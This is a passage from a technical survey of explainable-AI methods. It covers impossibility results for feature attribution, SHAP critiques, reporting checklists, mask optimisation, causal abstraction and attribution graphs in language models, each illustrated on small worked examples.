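*Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, a post on the Mindful Modeler blog, defends everyday use of these methods. In the blogger's experience, feature rankings, effect plots and SHAP usually give a coherent picture of a model, though the post admits that this evidence is anecdotal. It also mentions that people can combine SHAP values from many predictions into a plot of a feature's average effect. This gets around the theorem to some extent, because the theorem concerns a reader who has the scores for only one input, whereas computing the plot means running the model at neighbouring inputs, as in the direct approach. For g, the scores at 0.9 and 1.1 are 1.2 and 0.8, so a plot would show the fall. With several features, the plot can be harder to interpret, since joint effects make each score depend on the other features too.

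### Other impossibility results

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves a negative result without assuming completeness or linearity. It requires an attribution to point in a direction that gets the person a good enough outcome whenever one is within reach, and not to jump when the input changes slightly. For some continuous models, no attribution method can meet both requirements.

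The function x² is an example. Suppose a person needs an output of at least 1 and can move x by at most 1. From x = −0.1, only a decrease works, because it can reach −1.1, where the output is 1.21. An increase reaches at most 0.9, where the output is 0.81. From x = 0.1, only an increase works. To show which way to move, the attribution must therefore be negative at −0.1 and positive at 0.1. If it changes continuously, it is zero somewhere in between, and at that point it gives no direction even though the person can still reach an output of at least 1.

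Fokkema and colleagues give counterexamples for LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad is continuous, so it must fail to provide recourse for some models. For x², its score is 2x, which is zero only at x = 0, where moving in either direction works equally well. A failure at one point would do little harm, so the theorem's importance depends on how often such points occur in real models. One remedy is to let the explanation list several directions. At x = 0, it would list both.

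In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) show that a feature ranking cannot always be faithful, stable and complete when a model is retrained. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that the scores add up. If two features carry nearly the same information, one training run may rely mainly on the first and another on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model then has to reverse between runs, so it isn't stable. The only stable alternative is to report a tie, which makes the ranking incomplete. The proof takes four lines, and they checked it in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

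The size of the effect depends on the kind of model. Caraker and colleagues give an idealised account of gradient-boosted trees, which are built one after another to correct earlier errors. In this account, the feature that the model splits on first gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the credit of its near-copy, where ρ is their correlation. The ratio is about two when ρ is 0.7 and five when ρ is 0.9. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 trained models, which reduces reversals to below 1% but leaves interchangeable features tied.

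Each SHAP ranking can be right for its own model under this result, whereas the theorem about f and g shows that SHAP can mislead people about the model it explains. The danger here is treating one model's ranking as a fact about the data, or telling a loan applicant that income was the main reason for a refusal when a different random seed would have made it the debt-to-income ratio.

Later work has sometimes misread Bilodeau and colleagues. Caraker and colleagues write that Bilodeau and colleagues proved completeness and linearity incompatible, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Sarpong and Commey take the theorem to mean that methods will inevitably disagree, but all complete methods agree on f and g. They all fail there because the score they share doesn't contain the information the reader wants.

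The logic-based critics of SHAP have continued to produce counterexamples. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe a decision tree in which the only relevant feature has a SHAP score of 0, while the two irrelevant ones score about 0.08 and −0.5. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) responds to objections to the earlier example classifiers and extends the argument to models whose output can change only at a limited rate.

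These critics want to keep Shapley values. Létoffé and colleagues change the value function, basing it on which sets of features guarantee the prediction. With the version described earlier, the tree's scores become 1, 0 and 0. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, outline a practical way to estimate corrected scores, despite Huang and Marques-Silva's earlier doubts. The corrected scores add up to 1 whatever the model outputs, so they no longer divide up the output and are not complete in the sense that Bilodeau and colleagues use. The assumption behind the theorem therefore no longer holds.

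### Building attributions from simple functions

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, think the usual axioms are too restrictive. They consider methods that are complete and linear, give no credit to ignored features, and change only a little when the model's outputs change a little. They prove that any such method stays close to a version of Gradient × Input. The gap depends on how sharply the model curves, and is zero for a linear model. They therefore keep linearity but drop completeness and the rule about ignored features.

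The starting point is a simple model whose explanation seems obvious. It takes two features between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside. The first feature gets credit equal to the rectangle's height if its value lies within the rectangle's horizontal range. A tall rectangle puts little restriction on the second feature, so the output depends mostly on the first. Similarly, the second feature gets credit equal to the rectangle's width if its value lies within the vertical range.

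Any continuous function is approximately a sum of many small rectangles with different outputs. Linearity gives the attribution of the sum, and as the rectangles shrink, the scores become

φ1 = ∫ f(x1, y) dy and φ2 = ∫ f(x, x2) dx, with both integrals from 0 to 1.

Each score is the model's average output when one feature keeps its value and the other varies. To apply this to the small function at (2, 1), we rescale the first input to run from 0 to 1, like the second. The function becomes ReLU(2x1 + x2 − 1) and the point becomes (1, 1). The scores are (3/2, 1), which sum to 5/2, but the output is 2.

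Without the rule about ignored features, a feature the model ignores can receive a nonzero score. For the model f(x1, x2) = x1, the second feature scores 1/2 at every input because that is the model's average output. Subtracting the average output would make this score zero.

This choice also fails on the one-feature example. With a single feature there is nothing to average over, so the score is the output, which is 1 for both f and g. But the rectangle rule is only one option in the general framework, where a score is a weighted sum of the model's outputs over the whole input space and the weights can be negative. With a weight of 10 on the output at x = 1 and −10 on the output at x = 0.9, the scores would be 1 for f and −2 for g, which distinguishes them correctly. The exact gradient is not a weighted sum of this kind, because a tiny ripple can change a slope a lot while hardly changing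 any output.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau recover several removal methods by choosing different weights. For ReLU networks, they derive an exact formula that sums one term for each region where the network is linear. They also begin to search for the weights that score best on an evaluation measure, but the measure requires knowing in advance which features matter. As with Fanale's theorem for GRALIS, most of the framework's generality comes from linearity and continuity. Its main advantage is that users can design the weights for a particular question instead of using those determined by a set of axioms.

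### Reporting the choices behind an attribution

Sarpong and Commey start from the premise that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They leave the methods as they are and ask authors to publish five choices with every attribution, including the value function and the rule for passing scores back through a network. Their checklist has ten items in three parts.

| Part | What authors should report |
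|---|---|
| The question | The model and the output explained; what counts as a feature and how the scores are displayed; the baseline |
| The method | The value function or altered inputs; the path or sampling scheme; the axioms satisfied; the approximation error and random seeds |
| The evidence | Whether the scores change when the model's weights are randomised; a measure of faithfulness and one of stability; known ways the method can fail |

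One of their worked examples explains a credit-risk model with 14 features, using marginal SHAP and 1,000 reference samples. The report fits in a paragraph and includes a warning that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. That warning is useful, but none of the ten items requires retraining the model, which is how Caraker and colleagues would test whether the ranking of those two features stays the same.

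Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist for comparing two methods. The first step is to confirm that both explain the same output with the same features, the second is to compare their value functions and baselines, and the third is to measure the approximation error. Only a conflict that remains after these steps counts as a real disagreement. The checklist would prevent many false disagreements, but it is not an agreed standard.

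Even with complete reporting, though, a reader couldn't distinguish f from g by their scores, because the value function, baseline, path and scores could all be identical. The part of the checklist called "the question" covers the output, the features and the baseline, but not what the reader wants to infer. Adding that as an eleventh item would bring the checklist closer to Bilodeau and colleagues' advice to define the task first, and would sometimes show that the quickest way to find out is to change the feature and rerun the model.

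## Whether visualisation and attribution fit one framework

Every framework so far covers either visualisation or attribution. But Simonyan and colleagues used the same gradient for both in 2013, and the two can be closely related in a linear model.

Suppose a class score is w·x + b, where w contains one weight per pixel. The gradient is w for every photograph, so the saliency map shows the sizes of the weights. To visualise the class, we maximise w·x + b minus λ times the sum of squared pixel values. Setting the derivative to zero gives x = w/(2λ), so the class image and the saliency map differ only in scale and signs.

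Simonyan and colleagues used the linear case to motivate their maps, since a pixel with a large weight matters more to the score. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, see the same case as a failure, because the map is identical for every photograph and so can't show what mattered in one of them.

In a real network the gradient changes from image to image, so the two methods give different results. Only the saliency map can locate an object in a given photograph. Simonyan and colleagues entered a 2013 localisation contest with boxes drawn from their maps and had an error rate of 46.4%. The winner's was 29.9%, but Simonyan and colleagues had not trained their network on object locations.

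### Attribution by optimising a mask

Fong and Vedaldi turn attribution itself into a search. Their mask gives each pixel a number from 0 (deleted) to 1 (kept), and a constant colour, random noise or a blurred copy of the image fills the deleted areas. The search looks for the mask that minimises

output for the masked image + λ × amount deleted.

Take ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) at (2, 1), with zeros as the filling. If we delete a fraction d1 of x1 and d2 of x2, the quantity to minimise is

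ReLU(2 − 2d1 − d2) + λ(d1 + d2).

Deleting all of x1 adds a penalty of λ and lowers the output from 2 to 0. Deleting all of x2 adds the same penalty but lowers the output only to 1. Once x1 is deleted, deleting x2 as well would increase the penalty without lowering the output further. So for any λ between 0 and 2, the best mask deletes x1 alone, and for λ above 2 it deletes nothing.

Optimising the whole input with λ = 0.1 gave (5, 5), which is unrelated to the input (2, 1). The mask does depend on the input, since it deletes x1 at (2, 1) but would delete x2 at (1, 2). The two searches still have the same form. Masking (2, 1) can produce any input with x1 between 0 and 2 and x2 between 0 and 1. Finding the best mask, which gives (0, 1), is therefore feature visualisation with the sign reversed, restricted to that rectangle and with a penalty on departures from the original.

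Fong and Vedaldi also describe a preservation game, which maximises the output minus λ times the amount kept. This is the formula a(x) − λR(x). On the small function, keeping both features scores 2 − 2λ, keeping x1 alone scores 1 − λ, and keeping nothing scores 0. Below λ = 1 the best mask keeps everything, and above 1 it keeps nothing, so this version never singles out x1. The two games give different results because removing x1 is enough to destroy the joint effect, while preserving it takes both features.

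*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) avoids having to choose λ by fixing the mask's area. If the mask can keep only one of the two features, it keeps x1, because x1 alone gives an output of 1 and x2 alone gives 0.

Gradient × Input is the first step of the mask search. Fong and Vedaldi show that the slope of the output with respect to the mask, before any deletion, is xi · ∂f/∂xi, or (2, 1) here. Similarly, a saliency map shows how much an unpenalised visualisation starting from the photograph would change each pixel in its first step.

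On real networks, the mask search produces artefacts, as feature visualisation does. One mask added swirls to the rim of a cup, and another put sharp edges in the sky instead of deleting a pole. To reduce these artefacts, Fong and Vedaldi used total variation and random jitter, two regularisers also used in feature visualisation. They also searched over a coarse 28 by 28 grid of values and enlarged it to the size of the image.

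The resulting masks can contradict what a person would guess. For a photograph that the network labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon rather than the jar of sauce, and deleting each by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more. In a photograph of a truck, another method had highlighted the back bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the truck's probability from 0.717 to 0.850.

Fong and Vedaldi measured how large a box around the highlighted region had to be blurred to suppress the class. Averaged across many images, their mask needed a smaller box than other methods did, though the test suits a method that searches for small regions. A second test checked whether the strongest point of a map lies on the object. The mask scored 37%, occlusion 45% and the plain gradient 36%. Fong and Vedaldi had not expected the mask to do well on this test, since the smallest region that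 destroys a prediction may be only part of the object, or something beside it.

### The argument that every method is optimisation

Fong and Vedaldi also propose a general form, in which an explanation is a rule that predicts how the network responds. The best rule minimises the average prediction error plus λ times a regulariser. One such rule is "rotating the image by up to θ degrees doesn't change the label". The regulariser favours larger θ, because a rule that covers more rotations is more informative.

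We can build a broader argument from this form and the earlier frameworks.

1. Feature visualisation searches over inputs for a high activity minus a penalty.
2. Mask methods search over altered copies of one input for a low or high output, with a penalty on the mask.
3. LIME and Kernel SHAP search over linear models for the smallest mismatch with the network. Han and colleagues describe the gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion in the same way.
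4. In each case, the method selects an object z that minimises L(z, f) + λR(z), where L is a loss that involves the network f, and λ may be zero.
5. Therefore every method is regularised optimisation, and the methods differ only in what they search over, the loss and the regulariser.

| Method | Search over | Loss | Regulariser | Result on the small function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Inputs | Minus the output | Squared size, λ = 0.1 | The input (5, 5) |
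| Deletion mask | Masks for (2, 1) | The output | Amount deleted, λ = 1 | Delete x1 |
| Kernel SHAP | Linear models | Mismatch in outputs | None | Scores (3/2, 1/2) |
| SmoothGrad | Linear models | Mismatch in slopes | None | Scores (0.92, 0.92) |

Premise 1 holds for the optimisation objective, but not always for the published image, which also depends on where the search stopped. Premise 3 does not cover DeepLIFT or LRP, because their scores depend on the network's structure. "Every" in the conclusion is therefore too strong.

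DeepLIFT can be made to fit the optimisation framework, because its scores s minimise ‖z − s‖² over z, but so can any other quantity. For example, the size of the network's file in megabytes minimises (z − file size)², and nobody would call it an explanation. If we allow such losses, showing that a method fits the framework tells us nothing about interpretability.

A reasonable restriction is that we must be able to write down the loss without already knowing the method's output. Feature visualisation, masks and LIME easily meet this requirement. SmoothGrad is borderline because its loss contains the gradients that the method averages. DeepLIFT does not meet the requirement unless someone finds a better loss for it.

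The shared form is more useful when techniques for one method also help with another. Total variation and jitter, for example, help reduce similar artefacts in both visualisation and attribution masks. Shapley values don't benefit in this way, because computing them doesn't involve jittering an image. The strong connection is therefore between visualisation and mask-based attribution, rather than attribution as a whole.

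*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a similar scheme with the more modest aim of comparing existing methods, not replacing them, which seems a better use of it. It describes each method by the queries a researcher puts to the network, the simplified model that stands in for the network, and the measure of error. The table above shows the choices, but the input (5, 5) and the scores (3/2, 1/2) are still answers to different questions.

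### Combining methods in one interface

Methods can also work together without a common formula. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and colleagues treat visualisation and attribution as parts of an interface. They pair each activation in a hidden layer of GoogLeNet with an optimised image of what the unit responds to, and call the result a semantic dictionary. Attribution then shows how much each channel contributed to a class. For a photograph of a Labrador retriever, a reader can see that the network detected floppy ears and how much this supported the label.

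The small function can represent the last step. Let x1 be the activity of a floppy-ear channel, x2 the activity of a snout channel, and the output the score for "Labrador retriever". Olah and colleagues estimate each channel's effect as its activity times the gradient, which gives (2, 1). Shapley values would give (3/2, 1/2), but the pictures of an ear and a snout would stay the same. Olah and colleagues say that essentially any other attribution technique could replace theirs, which makes the interface flexible but does not resolve the disagreement between attribution methods.

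*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes the possible combinations as a grammar. Each element of an interface has a content, such as activity or attribution, and a style of presentation, such as an optimised image or a heatmap. It also divides up the layer by position, channel or neuron. None of these divisions is ideal, because positions and channels hide detail and there are tens of thousands of single neurons. The paper therefore uses matrix factorisation to combine neurons that tend to be active together into a small set of groups for each photograph.

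An explanation that combines the two methods depends on both being right. If a channel responds to different things in different photographs, its visualisation may not show what it responded to in the photograph being explained, and the attribution could also be wrong. Olah and colleagues are more confident about attribution between neighbouring layers, where the mapping is close to linear. The earlier finding that the main attribution methods agree on linear functions supports this.

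*GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) extends this kind of combination to decision rules, counterfactuals (changes to an input that would alter the output) and explanations written by language models. The framework records which operations each method performs on the data, the model and the output, and what evidence supports each claim. Zhong says that describing a method this way doesn't establish that its explanation is faithful or that anyone understands it.

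### Attribution to inputs, training data and components

Zhang and colleagues instead look for what is common to methods that attribute an output to different targets. Their table has a row for each of the three shared techniques and a column for each target. A shortened version follows.

| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Model components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Occlusion | Leave one example out and retrain | Replace a component's activity |
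| Gradients | Saliency maps | Influence functions | Attribution patching |
| Linear approximation | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

Influence functions use first and second derivatives of the training loss to estimate the effect of leaving out a training example, without retraining the model. COAR gives each model component a score and predicts the effect of removing several components by adding up their scores.

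Attribution patching compares a normal run of the model with a corrupted one. It estimates the effect of copying one component's activity from the normal run into the corrupted run. To do this, it multiplies the difference in activity by the gradient in the corrupted run. Suppose x1 and x2 in the small function are components with activities (2, 1) in the normal run and (0, 0) in the corrupted one. Copying x1 would raise the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at (0, 0) is zero, so attribution patching predicts no effect. Gradients have the same weakness when applied to input features.

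The table is useful in practice because a known failure in one column suggests that methods in the others may have similar problems. Zhang and colleagues also use gaps in the table to suggest research. For instance, they list methods that use second derivatives for features and for training data, but none for components.

Zhang and colleagues report several opposing views. One is that the three fields have done well separately and should continue that way. For example, researchers developing a method that scores training examples may learn more from other ways of selecting data than from saliency maps. Zhang and colleagues accept that comparisons are easier within a field, but think a shared view adds new directions. Saphra and Wiegreffe object that different communities mean different things by attribution. Zhang and colleagues consider this compatible with their position, since they claim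 that the fields share techniques, not that they share meanings.

They also concede that some methods don't fit, including sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activity into units that are active only occasionally. This exception matters most for joining visualisation to attribution, because researchers use sparse autoencoders to find units worth describing, and the table has no category for methods that describe a unit. The table also omits feature visualisation.

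### Causal abstraction

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) propose a framework in which an explanation is a simple algorithm. The algorithm explains the network if each of its variables corresponds to a part of the network, and changing that part has the same effect as changing the variable.

Their main example is a task with two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. A natural algorithm decides whether the first pair matches, then whether the second does, and then compares the two results. To test whether a network works this way, we can swap activity between two runs.

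1. Run the network on triangle, triangle, triangle, square. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false".
2. Run it on square, triangle, triangle, triangle, and record the units that are supposed to represent "the first pair matches". Here it doesn't.
3. Repeat the first run with the recorded activity in those units.
4. According to the algorithm, neither pair now matches, so the network's answer should change to "true".

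Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. They hand-built a network that passes all such tests, and they use the theory to describe many methods for studying a model's components, including activation patching, ablation and sparse autoencoders.

The framework's connection to the attribution methods is looser. LIME becomes an algorithm with only two variables, the input and the output, and Geiger and colleagues say that this reveals nothing meaningful about the steps in between. They also show that one can compute an interchange intervention from Integrated Gradients by subtracting the sum of the scores from the output. On the small function with a zero baseline, this gives 2 − (4/3 + 2/3) = 0, which is correct. The Shapley values also give 2 − (3/2 + 1/2) = 0, as would any other complete method, because the framework uses only the total and does not determine how to divide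 it.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* classifies the evidence from feature attribution as associational, whereas Geiger and colleagues treat feeding the model an input as an intervention. Janzing and colleagues' distinction between the numbers entered into an algorithm and the real-world object they describe explains most of this difference. For example, setting an applicant's income to zero in a credit model shows nothing about what would happen if the applicant lost their job.

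Causal abstraction faces a version of the objection that everything is optimisation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the maps between the network's activity and the algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complicated. In one experiment, language models with random weights matched an algorithm for identifying who receives an object in a sentence, with 100% accuracy on interchange interventions.

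The small function illustrates the problem. The algorithm "add the inputs, subtract 1, and replace negative results with zero" clearly describes a single ReLU that receives x1 + x2 − 1. The rewired network from earlier, ReLU(x1 − 1) + ReLU(x2 − ReLU(1 − x1)), never adds x1 and x2 directly, and no weighted sum of the numbers entering its ReLUs equals x1 + x2 for all inputs. However, a nonlinear map can recover x1 + x2 from the numbers entering the two outer ReLUs. The output depends only on these two numbers, so the algorithm passes the test when both are swapped, even though the network computes the output differently.

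Allowing only linear maps prevents this but assumes that networks store information linearly. Geiger and colleagues don't want to build that assumption into the theory, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complicated a map should be.

Geiger and colleagues don't include feature visualisation in their list of methods, but *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) describes both feature visualisation and attribution in causal terms. Gradient attribution replaces the network with a linear model near one input. Feature visualisation reduces the network to a single path from the input to a unit and looks for the intervention on the input that activates the unit most. Hesse and colleagues argue that both overlook units that respond to the absence of something.

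A simple Irish setter score is ReLU(x1 − x2), where x1 is evidence for the setter and x2 represents the snout of another breed. At (1, 0) the output is 1, partly because the other snout is missing. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients and occlusion both give x2 a score of zero. If inputs can't be negative, the image that maximises the output also leaves out that snout. Hesse and colleagues propose similar remedies for visualisation and attribution. For visualisation, they minimise x1 − x2, the input to the ReLU, which leads to (0, 1) for inputs between 0 and 1 and shows the snout. For attribution, they explain the setter score on pictures of other dogs. At (2, 1), where the other snout is present, Integrated Gradients gives x2 a score of −1.

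To test whether real networks use absences, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most activate each channel in the last layer of a ResNet-50 and pasted a patch into a corner. The average activity was 0.18 without a patch, 0.16 with a random patch and 0.03 with a patch that had produced very low activity elsewhere. Pasting eight such low-activity patches changed the network's label for 84% of images, while random patches changed it for 8%. Much of that difference came from new evidence for other classes. When the patches were only allowed to reduce activity, the label changed for 8.2% of images with low-activity patches and 3.5% with random ones. The effect on labels is therefore real but modest. The common description was still useful because it exposed a limitation that both families share.

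### Attribution graphs in a language model

Recent work on language models uses descriptions of units and attributions between them in one procedure. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents the result as an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead from a prompt to the model's next token. The Anthropic team built such graphs for a small 18-layer model and for the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

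1. Ordinary neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so they train a substitute for the model's neuron layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. Training minimises the error in reproducing those layers' outputs plus a penalty that keeps most of the new units inactive, which is itself a regularised optimisation.
2. They label the new units by looking at the texts that activate them and the tokens they promote.
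3. For one prompt, they hold the attention weights and the divisors in the normalisation layers fixed. Each active unit's direct effect on a later unit is then its activity times a constant weight.
4. They remove the units and connections with little influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the units and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains.
5. They suppress groups of units in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

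Step 3 avoids the dispute over which input gets credit for a joint effect, because the graph doesn't divide a unit's output among its inputs. The effects entering a unit add up exactly to the number it receives before its threshold, and the main attribution methods all divide a sum among its terms in the same way.

For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku contains parallel paths. One computes that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Others estimate the size of the sum, and together the paths give 95. Understanding this from the graph requires both the labels, which describe what the units represent, and the connections, which show which units affected the answer.

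The labels are unusually reliable here because Ameisen and colleagues plotted each unit's activity on every two-digit addition problem. The plots describe the unit completely for these problems, whereas an image that maximises a unit shows little about how it responds to other inputs.

When the team suppressed the units for a final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the rough size but added 9 to 9. When they suppressed the units for a final 9, it answered 91, though by the same reasoning the answer should have been 92. Across prompts, most interventions agreed with the graphs in direction, with some deviations.

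A larger concern is that the graph describes a substitute for the original model. On test prompts that excluded the easiest cases, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model led to the same next token as the original only half the time. Ameisen and colleagues correct the remaining errors for each prompt they study, so the outputs match, but the substitute may still compute them differently. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced software for making these graphs for other models, says the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps.

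Holding attention fixed also leaves out why the model moved information from one word to another. When the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph traced the three letters to "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" but showed almost no influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affected where the model attended, which the graph can't show.
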